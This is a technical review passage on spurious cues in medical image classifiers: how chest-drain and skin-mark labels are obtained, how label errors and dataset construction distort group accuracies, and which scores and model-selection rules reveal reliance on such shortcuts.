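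Saab and colleagues did cover both classes. They used the SIIM-ACR collection of 12,047 X-rays, 2,669 of which show a pneumothorax. They split it into 10,096 training, 951 validation and 1,000 test images. Their code release, *spatial specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022), has hand-made tube labels for 1,951 X-rays, exactly as many as the validation and test sets contain together, so the training images evidently have none. These labels are enough to score a model on every group, but not to train one with Group DRO. Kina and Petersen later used them with 10,675 SIIM-ACR images and acknowledge that some of their training and validation images had no drain label. By these counts, more than 80% of the 10,675 images had none.

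### Hand labels on skin images

Skin images have more cues to label. Bissoto and colleagues marked seven by hand: dark corners, hair, the border of the gel used for dermoscopy, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. They labelled 2,594 images from the 2018 ISIC challenge and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, which took more than 24,000 yes-or-no decisions.

They do not report how often two annotators agreed. However, networks trained on the labels could recognise all seven marks, some of them even with 90% of the picture covered. Networks could not have learned random labels, so the annotators must have been fairly consistent. They could still have been consistently wrong, for example by overlooking short or pale hairs. Any errors would also weaken the measured correlation between a mark and cancer, which may partly explain why Bissoto and colleagues found only modest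 correlations.

Wegley and colleagues drew outlines for the much larger ISIC 2019 collection. To mark ink, annotators went through the images, opened each inked one in an editing program and painted over the ink in bright green. For vignetting (the dark rim left by a round lens), they resized a black circle until it covered the unaffected part of the picture. They found vignetting in 9,187 of the 25,331 images, far more than contained rulers or ink. Three reviewers then checked the ink outlines and two checked the vignetting, and senior investigators settled disagreements. The team did not publish a measure of agreement for either.

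The ruler labels are weaker. A network called ChimeraNet drew the first version, and annotators corrected it where they thought necessary. In an earlier test on HAM10000, ChimeraNet classified 98.2% of pixels correctly, which is easy when most pixels contain neither hair nor ruler. It scored 0.65 on a stricter measure, the area its outlines shared with the reference divided by the combined area of both. According to the file names, hair and rulers also share one type of mask, so a researcher can't use the existence of a mask as a yes-or-no ruler label, because the mask may show only hair.

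### Labels from reports and detectors

Murali and colleagues labelled drains in ChestX-ray14 using a model trained on another dataset, MIMIC-CXR. With radiologists, they listed terms for the relevant drains, such as pigtail catheter and thoracostomy tube. They searched the MIMIC-CXR reports for these terms with RadGraph, a program that extracts clinical terms and the relations between them. They then trained a DenseNet-121 on the resulting labels to detect drains and ran it on the ChestX-ray14 images. They do not report that anyone looked at these images to label the drains.

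Each step can add errors. A report may mention a tube that staff have just removed, or leave out one that has been in place for days. The detector also had to work on images from a different hospital.

The only check described is that the labels reproduced the known performance gap between pneumothorax with and without a drain. This is reasonable evidence for the labels on images with a pneumothorax, since random labels would have produced no gap. It doesn't test the drain labels on healthy images, because both groups were compared with the same healthy patients.

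Kina and Petersen's CheXpert labels come from a detector too. They trained a DenseNet-121 on the student labels from Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues and ran it on every frontal X-ray in CheXpert. To reduce errors, they kept only images that scored above the 90th percentile or below the 10th percentile of the scores on their validation set. The detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on a balanced test set of 60 images, which is so small that the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.94. The published student labels also cover only images with a pneumothorax label, whereas Kina and Petersen needed the detector to work on healthy patients as well.

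### Groups found by clustering

Some methods try to find the groups without any labels for the cue. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) starts from a trained network and computes a heat map for each image. It links each heat map to its most similar neighbours and looks for clusters in the resulting graph. A person then inspects each cluster and decides what it means, for example "the network used the drain" or "the network used the lung". Every image in a cluster gets the same label.

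Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, illustrate SpRAy with handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red. The heat maps form two clean clusters, one for images classified by colour and one for those classified by shape. They then tested SpRAy in a harder setting, with little data and very small misaligned groups. They ran each correction method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They concluded that SpRAy performs poorly when the features are complex or the groups are severely imbalanced.

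SpRAy may miss small groups partly because of how it links images. If it links every image to its ten nearest neighbours and a group has only six images, each of the six must have at least five links to images outside the group, so the group can easily end up in a larger cluster. Unlike a hand label, SpRAy's label records whether the network used the drain in an image, so an image with a drain that the network ignored could end up among those without one.

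Other methods use guessed groups directly in training. GEORGE clusters a network's internal features and treats the clusters as groups in Group DRO. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network, collects the images it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them. Saab and colleagues measured an AUROC on the misaligned SIIM-ACR test images of 0.46 for standard training, 0.56 for JTT and 0.63 for GEORGE.

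Guessing the groups therefore helped, although a score of 0.63 is still poor. The comparison did not include Group DRO with true drain labels, so it doesn't show how much performance was lost by guessing. JTT has a particular problem with labels mined from reports, because it also treats an image with the wrong diagnosis label as a mistake and gives it extra weight. Saab and colleagues could compute these scores only because they had labelled the test images by hand.

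The table compares the main sources of cue labels. Developers can also derive drain labels from a network's internal features, an approach that belongs with the methods for removing a cue.

| Labels | Images | Human work | Check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drains on ChestX-ray14, Cheplygina and colleagues | 3,543, all with a pneumothorax label | Two students read every image | Detector trained on them had an AUROC of 0.896 on held-out radiologist labels |
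| Four tube types on PadChest, Cheplygina and colleagues | 1,011 | Two students read every image | Kappa of 0.72 for drains against labels taken from reports |
| Tubes on SIIM-ACR, Saab and colleagues | 1,951, both classes | Labelled by hand | No figure in their description of the dataset |
| Seven marks on skin images, Bissoto and colleagues | 3,466 | Seven decisions per image | Networks could learn all seven; no agreement figure |
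| Marks on ISIC 2019, Wegley and colleagues | 25,331 | Outlines by hand for ink and vignetting, software with corrections for rulers | Reviewers checked ink and vignetting; no agreement figure |
| Drains on ChestX-ray14, Murali and colleagues | The whole collection is possible | A list of terms | Reproduced the known drain gap |
| Drains on CheXpert, Kina and Petersen | All frontal images, most then discarded | None beyond the student labels | AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images |
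| SpRAy clusters, Delzer and Bender | Any number | Inspecting clusters | Unreliable when groups are very small |

### What detector errors do to a rare group

A detector that is usually right can still put many wrong images in a rare group. Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays without a pneumothorax, 50 of which show a drain. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 90% of the drains and wrongly flags 10% of the images without one. It therefore flags 45 images that show a drain and 95 that don't, so about two thirds of the images it labels as having a drain are wrong.

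| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as drain | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged images, or 32%, belong in the group. If the detector's errors are unrelated to those of the model under test, the measured accuracy for the group is

$$0.32\times(\text{accuracy with a drain}) + 0.68\times(\text{accuracy without a drain}).$$

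So most of the score for "healthy with a drain" comes from patients without a drain. The next table applies this to three invented models.

| Model | True accuracy with a drain | True accuracy without a drain | Measured accuracy of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 20% | 95% | 71% |
| Correction A | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| Correction B | 50% | 96% | 81% |

The model with standard training wrongly diagnoses a pneumothorax in 80% of healthy patients with a drain, yet its measured accuracy is 71%. Correction A raises true accuracy on these patients by 40 percentage points but measured accuracy by only nine. Correction B has slightly higher measured accuracy than A, although its true accuracy on these patients is ten points lower. This supports the advice from Cheplygina and colleagues that researchers may train on non-expert labels but should never use them to claim that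 one algorithm is better than another. The advice applies even more strongly to labels from a detector.

The bias can also go the other way. A detector and the pneumothorax model might both mistake a monitoring wire for a drain. The model would then also misclassify the wrongly flagged images, and the measured accuracy would be closer to the true figure, or even below it.

The detector in this example is better than the published ones. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width for images with and without a drain, 90% sensitivity and specificity correspond to an AUROC of about 0.965. Under the same assumption, the NEATX detector's AUROC of 0.896 corresponds to sensitivity and specificity of about 81%, and Kina and Petersen's 0.84 to about 76%.

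Specificity matters most for a rare group. If a detector correctly flags 45 images with drains, it can wrongly flag only five of the 950 others for 90% of its flags to be right, which requires a specificity of 99.5%. A detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity labels a group more reliably when the group makes up a larger share of the images. In the invented set of 1,000 X-rays, 40 of the 200 pneumothorax images have no drain. This detector would label 52 of the 200 as undrained, and 36 of those labels (69%) would be right.

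Keeping only the most confident scores, as Kina and Petersen did, raises specificity by discarding images. With bell-shaped scores, an AUROC of 0.84 and a validation set in which half the images have a drain, about 94% of the images above their upper cut-off would have one. But the detector also has to label healthy patients, who have drains less often. If 13% of them do, as in Munich, only about 72% of their images above the cut-off would have a drain.

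Kina and Petersen also kept only one image per patient, preferring misaligned ones. This probably adds labelling errors, because a healthy patient with several X-rays has several chances of a false drain label, and the selection favours the X-ray with that label. Healthy images wrongly labelled as drained would tend to raise the AUROC on the misaligned half, since a network that relies on drains gives them low scores. The 0.226 that Kina and Petersen measured may therefore understate how much their network relied on drains, whereas selecting conspicuous drains has the opposite effect.

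A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can use them to estimate the true accuracy, but less precisely than with correct labels. In the example, the standard error for the first model would be about 12 percentage points, compared with 6 if someone had labelled the 50 drained images correctly. The method also fails if the detector and the model make the same mistakes.

Having a person check the flagged images is usually better. In the example, the person reads 140 X-rays instead of 1,000 and keeps the 45 that belong in the group. The five X-rays whose drains the detector missed remain in the wrong group, and those drains are probably the hardest to see. Finding them takes much more work, since a random sample of 200 unflagged images would contain only about one.

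## Building training and test sets from the labelled images

Once every image has labels for the disease and the cue, researchers decide how many images from each group go into training and testing. They can keep the hospital's mix, resample the images until the cue predicts the disease as strongly as they want, or combine X-rays from two hospitals so that the site predicts the disease. The same model can look accurate on one of these sets and worse than chance on another.

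### Keeping the natural mix

The simplest method is to split the images at random and report accuracy separately for each group. This keeps every image, and the average accuracy reflects the hospital's actual mix of patients. The cue predicts the disease equally well in the training and test sets, so a model's reliance on it shows only in the group accuracies.

However, a random split keeps rare groups rare. In the invented set of 1,000 X-rays, a random 10% test set would include about four patients with an untreated pneumothorax.

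Researchers can also change the mix by choosing which patients to include. Kumar et al. (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used CheXpert images of patients who were healthy or had fluid around the lung (a pleural effusion), and excluded everyone with another disease. Many of the excluded patients presumably had medical devices but no effusion, so leaving them out probably made devices a better predictor of effusion than they are in the hospital. A device was visible in 2,600 of the 2,860 images with an effusion and in 350 of the 3,806 healthy ones. Some of these group sizes are round numbers, which suggests that Kumar et al. chose them. The team put a random 20% of the images in the test set, which would include about 52 effusions without a device.

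### Resampling to a chosen link

To control the link, researchers fix the share of each class that is aligned. At an aligned share of 75%, three quarters of the pneumothorax images have a drain and three quarters of the others do not. If the two classes are to be the same size, the scarcest group limits how many images each class can have. For an aligned share *c*, that number is

$$N=\min\left(\frac{n_{\text{disease, drain}}}{c},\ \frac{n_{\text{disease, no drain}}}{1-c},\ \frac{n_{\text{healthy, drain}}}{1-c},\ \frac{n_{\text{healthy, no drain}}}{c}\right)$$

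where each *n* is the number of images available in a group. The invented set has 160, 40, 40 and 760, which gives:

| Aligned share | Images per class | Images kept out of 1,000 | Images in each misaligned group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 160 | 40 |
| 75% | 160 | 320 | 40 |
| 80% | 200 | 400 | 40 |
| 90% | 177 | 354 | 18 |
| 95% | 168 | 336 | 8 |

Even the best case discards 60% of the images, and the test set must also include misaligned images. If the researcher holds back 25 from each misaligned group, 15 per group remain for training, and the training set with 75% aligned images shrinks from 320 to 120.

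Resampling also raises the prevalence from 20% to 50%, so precision and calibration no longer apply to the original hospital. Group accuracies and AUROC still do if the researcher picked images at random within each group.

Kina and Petersen used an aligned share of 75% in their training and validation sets for both CheXpert and SIIM-ACR. Their CheXpert splits have 2,307 training, 577 validation and 100 test images, and their SIIM-ACR splits have 8,460, 2,115 and 100. Both test sets have 25 images in each of the four groups, so drains do not predict pneumothorax there.

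Keeping one image per patient and only the most confident drain labels left 2,984 of CheXpert's 224,316 images, or 1.3%. Kina and Petersen had only 1,951 hand-labelled SIIM-ACR images and put 100 of them in the test set, so they could have enforced the 75% share on at most 1,851 of the 10,575 training and validation images. In the rest, drains are as common as they were in the original collection.

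### Mixing two hospitals

Site labels cost nothing, so mixing two hospitals avoids the work of labelling drains. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, combined CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR to test a training method that uses the borders of the image. The label was pneumonia, and they built the set as follows:

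1. For training, take 90% of the pneumonia images from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert.
2. For testing, reverse the proportions, with 90% of the pneumonia images from CheXpert and 90% of the healthy ones from MIMIC-CXR.
3. Discard healthy images until both classes are the same size in each set.
4. Shrink every image to 32 by 32 pixels.

The training set has 12,446 images and the test set has 400. Based on the stated percentages, each misaligned group has 180 test images and each aligned group has 20.

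A program that knew only the site would be right on 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images. The network with standard training was right on 89% of held-out images with the training mix and 37% of the test images. The two sets differ only in their proportions, so these two figures are enough to estimate accuracy on aligned and misaligned images. If *a* is the accuracy on aligned images and *m* the accuracy on misaligned ones, then

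$$0.9a+0.1m=0.89,\qquad 0.1a+0.9m=0.37,$$

so *a* is about 96% and *m* about 31%. The network relied heavily on the site, though not completely.

The reversed test reveals a site detector with one overall score, without any group scores. But almost no real hospital would have these proportions, so 37% isn't a forecast of how the network would do elsewhere.

Shrinking the images makes the test harder to interpret. An adult chest X-ray is about 35 by 43 cm, so at 32 by 32 each pixel covers more than a centimetre. This resolution blurs small patches of pneumonia but preserves differences in overall brightness between the hospitals. The network may therefore have relied on the site more than it would have at the usual 224 by 224 pixels.

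It is also unclear what score a network that did not rely on spurious cues would get on the X-rays. For Waterbirds, Puli and colleagues trained a reference model on birds with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, and it reached 90%. They could not build one for the X-rays, because each hospital's images contain other cues, such as differences between departments' scanners, that the collections do not record.

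### What is in CXRMultisite

For CXRMultisite, the two-hospital set in their SubpopBench benchmark, Yang and colleagues cite Puli and colleagues and give the same description, with 90% of patients with pneumonia from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of healthy patients from CheXpert. The resulting set is very different because they kept far more of the images without pneumonia and split the data at random (85% training, 5% validation, 10% test). The test set therefore has the same link between hospital and pneumonia as the training set, and a model that only detects the hospital would still do well on average.

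Yang and colleagues give the sizes of only the largest and smallest training groups, which contain 299,089 and 574 images. They also report how unevenly the images are divided between the two classes and between the two sites, which is enough to estimate the sizes of the other two groups.

| Training images | Puli and colleagues (calculated) | CXRMultisite |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, aligned | 5,601 | about 5,200 |
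| Pneumonia, misaligned | 622 | 574 |
| No pneumonia, aligned | 5,601 | 299,089 |
| No pneumonia, misaligned | 622 | about 33,300 |
| Total | 12,446 | 338,134 |

The two sets have similar numbers of pneumonia images, and the aligned share is about 90% in both, but pneumonia makes up half of one set and less than 2% of the other. Even at the CXRMultisite hospital that supplies most of the pneumonia cases, only about 13% of images are labelled pneumonia. A program that used only the site would therefore be most accurate if it never predicted pneumonia. It would be right 98% of the time but miss every case in both pneumonia groups, including the aligned one.

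Low worst-group accuracy on CXRMultisite can thus come from the rarity of pneumonia as well as from the site. Yang and colleagues list the dataset under three problems: spurious correlation, unequal classes and unequal sites. Comparing the two pneumonia groups would help separate these causes. If a model does badly on both, it is probably predicting pneumonia too rarely at every site. If it fails only on the misaligned group, the site is the likelier cause.

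The largest group also does not fit the description. If 85% of the images went into training, the group had about 352,000 images before the split, but all of CheXpert has only 224,316 (*Self-Supervised Anatomical Consistency Learning for Vision-Grounded Medical Report Generation*, 2025). MIMIC-CXR is large enough, with 377,110 images according to PhysioNet, which distributes it. The counts therefore suggest that the link is reversed, with most of the pneumonia images from CheXpert and most of the others from MIMIC-CXR. Repeated CheXpert images could also explain the size, although Yang and colleagues write that they created the link by subsampling, which would not repeat any. Anyone who reports results on CXRMultisite should check the benchmark's code before saying which hospital goes with pneumonia.

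The people in this group also cannot all be healthy. In the benchmark's version of MIMIC-CXR, at most 60% of the 357,167 images, or about 214,000, have the label "No Finding". "Healthy" must therefore mean "not labelled with pneumonia", so the group includes patients with other lung diseases.

### Choosing the strength of the link

If both classes have the same aligned share, a classifier that uses only the cue has an AUROC equal to that share, so the constructed sets can be compared with real hospital data. This AUROC is 0.75 for Kina and Petersen's splits and 0.90 for the two-hospital mixtures. In the hand-labelled Munich images, a perfect tube detector would have had an AUROC of 0.80. A 75% share is therefore close to the natural strength of the drain cue, while a 90% share is a harsher test than the Munich images, and Waterbirds, at 95%, is harsher still.

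A stronger link between cue and label in the training set makes it easier to show that networks use the cue, and leaves more room for a correction method to improve the score. It also leaves fewer training images in which the cue and label disagree. When the link is 100%, there are no such images to learn from, as in the early COVID-19 collections.

At 50% the cue does not predict the label, so this mix is a useful control. In *Demonstrating The Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-ray Image-based Diagnostics*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2022) trained pneumonia detectors on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert combined. They found that the networks learned much less about the source of an image when the labels were balanced within each collection. Zech and colleagues likewise got their lowest internal score when the two hospitals in their pneumonia mixtures had equal prevalence.

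Some training methods need two or more training sets in which the cue is linked to the disease with different strengths, because they select features whose link to the disease stays the same across sets. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) describes one training set with 90% of its pneumonia patients from the NIH and another with 80%, with the rest from the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center. In the test set, only 10% came from the NIH. If the Guangzhou patients are mostly children, as the hospital's name suggests, a network could tell the sites apart by chest size. The cue would then come partly from the patients' bodies rather than the hospital's equipment.

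How strongly a drain predicts a pneumothorax depends on the class sizes as well as the aligned share. With classes of equal size, a 75% aligned share means that 75% of the patients with a drain have a pneumothorax. In SIIM-ACR, where at most a quarter of the 10,675 images show a pneumothorax, the same aligned share means that at most 50% do. Researchers should therefore publish all four group sizes for each split.

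### How much 25 images can show

The standard error of a measured accuracy is the typical size of the error that comes from testing on a limited number of images. For a true accuracy *p* and *n* independent images, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Kina and Petersen's test groups have 25 images each. CXRMultisite's smallest training group has 574 images, and its test set is about 11.8% of the size of its training set, so its smallest test group should have about 68 images. By the same reasoning, its smallest validation group should have about 34.

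| Images in the group | SE at 50% accuracy | SE at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 points | 8.0 points |
| 34 | 8.6 points | 6.9 points |
| 68 | 6.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 180 | 3.7 points | 3.0 points |

A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate. A model that scores 80% on 25 images could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 64% to 96%.

Comparing two models on the same images is more precise, because only the images on which they disagree matter. For the difference to be significant in a two-sided sign test at the 5% level, the better model must still be right on at least six images that the other gets wrong, even if the reverse never happens. Six images amount to an accuracy gain of 24 percentage points on a set of 25, or nine points on a set of 68.

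Kina and Petersen report AUROCs instead, on 50 aligned and 50 misaligned images. For the misaligned AUROC of 0.226, the usual approximation gives a standard error of about 0.07. Their published spread over ten runs is 0.017, about a quarter of that, because it measures how much the result changes when they retrain the network. If every run used the same test images, this spread leaves out the variation due to which patients were in the test set. The spread that Yang and colleagues report over three random seeds has the same limitation.

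A test set doesn't need the same mix as the training set, so researchers can put more of the rare group into it. Estimating an accuracy of 80% on that group with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points takes 256 images. At CXRMultisite's natural proportions, that would require a test set of about 150,000 X-rays, almost four times its current size. The whole dataset has only about 676 images from the rare group, and putting 256 of them in the test set would leave about 390 for training instead of 574. Correction methods such as Group DRO depend on those training images.

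### Patients on both sides of the split

These standard errors assume that every image comes from a different patient, which is rarely true of a random sample of X-rays. CheXpert has 65,240 patients, with an average of 3.4 images each. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports 65,379 patients in MIMIC-CXR, with an average of almost six images each.

If a researcher splits the images at random, without grouping them by patient, and puts 85% into training, a test image from a patient with three X-rays has a 98% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set. The network can benefit from having seen the same ribs, pacemaker or drain with the same label, which inflates its score without making it better at recognising the disease. Yang and colleagues describe their split as random but do not say whether they divided images or patients. *When More is Less*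 (2023), a study of training on pairs of hospital collections, splits by patient, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and keeps the same split for every random seed.

Splitting by patient can still leave several images of the same patient in a test group, so the images in that group are not independent. If the 68 images in CXRMultisite's smallest test group came from 34 patients with two images each, and a model always got both of a patient's images right or both wrong, the standard error at 50% accuracy would be 8.6 percentage points instead of 6.1.

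One patient's images can also fall into several groups. Someone may have an untreated pneumothorax on Monday, a drain and some remaining air on Tuesday, and a drain with a fully expanded lung on Friday. The first and last images are misaligned and the middle one is aligned. A researcher who splits by patient has to put all three in the same set and then recheck the group sizes. Using one image per patient, as Kina and Petersen did for CheXpert, solves both problems but discards the other images.

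### Datasets that share a name

In many tables of results for correction methods, the "CheXpert" and "MIMIC-CXR" columns use groups unrelated to drains or hospitals. In SubpopBench, the label for both datasets is "No Finding", and the groups combine its two values with the patient's race (White, Black or Other) and sex, giving 12 groups.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) follows SubpopBench and calls race and gender the spuriously correlated attributes in CheXpert. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) do the same in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*. But Yang and colleagues measured the association between attribute and label with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and got 0.03 for CheXpert and 0.15 for MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.32 for CXRMultisite and 0.87 for Waterbirds. They do not list CheXpert or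 MIMIC-CXR, the two single-hospital sets, under spurious correlation.

| Study | Label | What defines the groups besides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Ye and colleagues | No Finding | Race and sex |
| Kina and Petersen | Pneumothorax | Chest drain |
| Kumar et al. | Pleural effusion | Any medical device |
| Puli and colleagues | Pneumonia | CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR as the site |

The difference matters when someone cites a gain on "CheXpert" as evidence that a method removes medical shortcuts. Ye and colleagues report that their method raised worst-group accuracy from 22.0% with standard training to 73.6%, while average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.9%. About 90% of the images in SubpopBench's CheXpert belong to one class, so a model that always predicted that class would have an average accuracy of about 90% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Much of the gain probably comes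 from handling the rarer class better. It doesn't show whether the model would find a pneumothorax in a patient without a drain.

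## Choosing the score and selecting the model

Researchers need a score to choose one network from the many versions that training produces and to report how well it works. A score that rewards reliance on drains can mislead them in both tasks.

### Three models on one test set

Suppose we add a third model, a drain-first reader, to the drain detector and the lung reader tested on the invented set of 1,000 X-rays. It ranks every image with a drain above every image without one. Among the images with a drain, and among those without, it ranks images by whether they show a rim of air, which it detects as well as the lung reader does. For scores that need a cut-off, assume it labels every image with a drain positive and every other image negative.

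| Score | Drain detector | Lung reader | Drain-first reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 85% | 0% |
| AUROC on aligned images | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |
| AUROC on misaligned images | 0 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean of the two AUROCs | 0 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Pooled AUROC, all images together | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.96 |
| Worst-class precision | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| Sensitivity without a drain, at 10% false alarms in healthy patients without a drain | 10% | 85% | 85% |

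The pooled AUROC is the same for the drain detector and the lung reader, and it is highest for the drain-first reader. Worst-group accuracy identifies both models that rely on drains, but it doesn't distinguish between them. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain, the drain detector would be useless and the drain-first reader would be as good as the lung reader. The last row shows that difference, but it doesn't show that on a mixed ward the drain-first reader would rank every healthy patient with a drain above every patient with an untreated pneumothorax.

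### Why the pooled AUROC looks good

A pooled AUROC compares every diseased image with every healthy one, and most of those pairs are easy for a network that relies on drains. If a share *u* of the diseased images have a drain and a share *v* of the healthy ones do not, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = uv\,A_{\text{aligned}} + (1-u)(1-v)\,A_{\text{misaligned}} + \big[u(1-v)+(1-u)v\big]A_{\text{same}},$$

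where *A*<sub>same</sub> is the AUROC for pairs in which both images have a drain or neither does.

Kina and Petersen report the first two AUROCs of their network with standard training, 0.995 and 0.226, but not the third. A reasonable guess for the third is 0.73, because the first two both came to 0.73 after they rescaled the network's outputs separately for images with and without a drain. This rescaling should not change the order of images within either set.

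| Mix of test images | Aligned pairs | Misaligned pairs | Estimated pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal groups | 25% | 25% | 0.67 |
| 75% aligned, as in their training set | 56% | 6% | 0.85 |
| Invented set of 1,000 | 76% | 1% | 0.93 |

The network is the same in all three rows. With the invented set's mix, only 1% of pairs are misaligned, so a network that gets most of them wrong still has a pooled AUROC of 0.93. Even if *A*<sub>same</sub> were only 0.5, it would be 0.87.

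### The harmonic mean

To combine the aligned and misaligned AUROCs into one number, Kina and Petersen use the harmonic mean, which they call a fairness score:

$$\frac{2\times 0.995\times 0.226}{0.995+0.226}=0.37.$$

The ordinary mean of the two is 0.61, slightly higher than the 0.60 of a second network with an AUROC of 0.60 on both halves, even though the first network ranks most misaligned pairs the wrong way round. The harmonic mean is 0.37 for the first network and 0.60 for the second. The AUROC on the worse half alone would also be higher for the second network, but it would not reflect any change in the better half.

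The harmonic mean does not show whether a classifier is weaker on aligned or misaligned images. With one of the corrections, a classifier built on MedSigLIP, a medical foundation model, scored 0.681 on aligned images and 0.857 on misaligned ones. Another, built on the foundation model MedImageInsight with standard training, scored 0.898 and 0.642. Their harmonic means are almost equal, at 0.76 and 0.75, but the second classifier still treats a drain as a sign of pneumothorax, while the first has probably been overcorrected and treats a drain as a sign that pneumothorax is absent.

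The harmonic mean also omits pairs with the same drain status, which are the only pairs in an emergency department where no patient has a drain. The drain-first reader therefore scores 0 even though it is useful there.

AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, so it can stay high while a model's yes-or-no answers get much worse, as happened when Winkler and colleagues added ink to skin images.

### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

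A model's accuracy is its sensitivity in a group of diseased patients and its specificity in a group of healthy patients. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lowest of two sensitivities and two specificities. None of these depends on how common the disease is, so worst-group accuracy doesn't show what fraction of a model's positive predictions are correct.

Measured worst-group accuracy is also biased downwards when groups are small, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be an underestimate. A model with a true accuracy of 80% in each of four groups of 25 images would average about 72% measured worst-group accuracy. The bias is largest for a model that is equally good in every group, since any of its groups can turn out to be the lowest.

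Yang and colleagues compute precision for both positive and negative predictions and take the lower of the two as the worst-case precision (listed as worst-class precision in the table above). On several of their datasets, they found a strong negative linear relation between this measure and worst-group accuracy. They warn that a model with high worst-group accuracy can have low precision, which they consider alarming in medical diagnosis.

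In the invented set, for example, the drain detector flags 200 patients, 160 of them correctly. The lung reader flags 250, 170 of them correctly. Its precision is therefore lower (68% against 80%), although its worst-group accuracy is 85 percentage points higher. Most of its extra false alarms come from the 760 healthy patients without a drain.

Worst-group accuracy and worst-class precision do not always trade off, though. On Waterbirds, in Yang and colleagues' runs with group labels, standard training reached 69.1% worst-group accuracy and 60.7% worst-class precision. LISA, a method that trains on blends of images, reached 88.7% and 79.5%, and average accuracy rose from 84.1% to 92.8%. The trade-off is more likely when a method improves worst-group accuracy mainly by calling more patients positive.

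They describe a similar trade-off with calibration error, which they found to be negatively correlated with worst-group accuracy. But lower calibration error is better, so a negative correlation would mean that the two improve together. It is unclear from their wording whether they reversed the sign.

Precision also depends heavily on prevalence, so it can be low for a rare disease even when the model is good. In CXRMultisite, about 1.7% of the training images are labelled pneumonia. At that prevalence, a model with 90% accuracy in all four groups would have a precision of only 14%. On a test set with classes of equal size, the same model would have a precision of 90%.

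A model's overall precision does not apply to every patient. The lung reader's precision was 68% overall, but 97% among patients with a drain and 31% among those without.

### Sensitivity on undrained cases

The most direct score for a program meant to find new pneumothoraces is its sensitivity in patients without a drain, measured at a false-alarm rate the hospital could accept. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported sensitivity at a false-alarm rate of 50%, which is far too high for most uses.

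The measured sensitivity depends on which healthy patients the researcher uses to set the false-alarm rate. If the drain-first reader may raise false alarms in 5% of all 800 healthy patients, the 40 healthy patients with a drain account for all 40 permitted false alarms. The reader then detects all 160 pneumothoraces with a drain and none of the 40 without one, yet its overall sensitivity is 80%. The last row of the table counts only patients without a drain, which shows how the reader would perform in an emergency department.

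This score uses a single cut-off and needs many images. Kina and Petersen's test set has 25 healthy images without a drain, so a 10% limit allows two false alarms, and the third-highest score among those images sets the cut-off. Researchers should therefore fix the cut-off on a larger validation set and check its false-alarm rate on the test images.

### What the selection rule costs

Training produces a different version of the network at every stage, and developers also try different settings, such as the learning rate. Yang and colleagues tested rules for deciding when to stop training if the validation images have no group labels. For each model, they compared the version a rule picked with the one that had the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. Developers could not choose the second version in practice, because that requires the test answers.

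The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost. The six-dataset average covers CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, and one dataset each of faces, online comments, clinical notes, and cats and dogs.

| Pick the version with the highest | Six datasets | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | CXRMultisite | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 0.8 |
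| Mean of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Overall AUROC | 8.4 | 10.4 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 30.9 | 5.1 | 8.2 | 7.2 |

Choosing by overall accuracy lost 30.9 points on CheXpert, where race and sex define the groups and one class is rare, because this rule favours versions that nearly always predict the common class. Worst-class accuracy, the lower of the accuracies on the diseased and healthy images, is low for these versions. The CheXpert result is good evidence for using worst-class accuracy when one class is rare, but it provides little evidence about drains.

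Worst-class accuracy was the best rule for selecting a model on ten of the 12 datasets. The exceptions were CelebA, a face dataset, and CXRMultisite, which both have a spurious cue. On CXRMultisite, the only X-ray dataset with such a cue, selecting by worst-class accuracy led to a loss of 6.9 points, compared with 8.2 for overall accuracy. This 1.3-point difference means little because the spread across models was more than ten points for each rule.

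The invented set suggests why worst-class accuracy can fail when there is a cue. The drain detector is right on 80% of the pneumothorax images and the lung reader on 85%, so the rule picks the lung reader. If the lung reader were right on only 78%, the rule would pick the drain detector, although its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Without drain labels, the many drained cases hide its failures on the few undrained ones.

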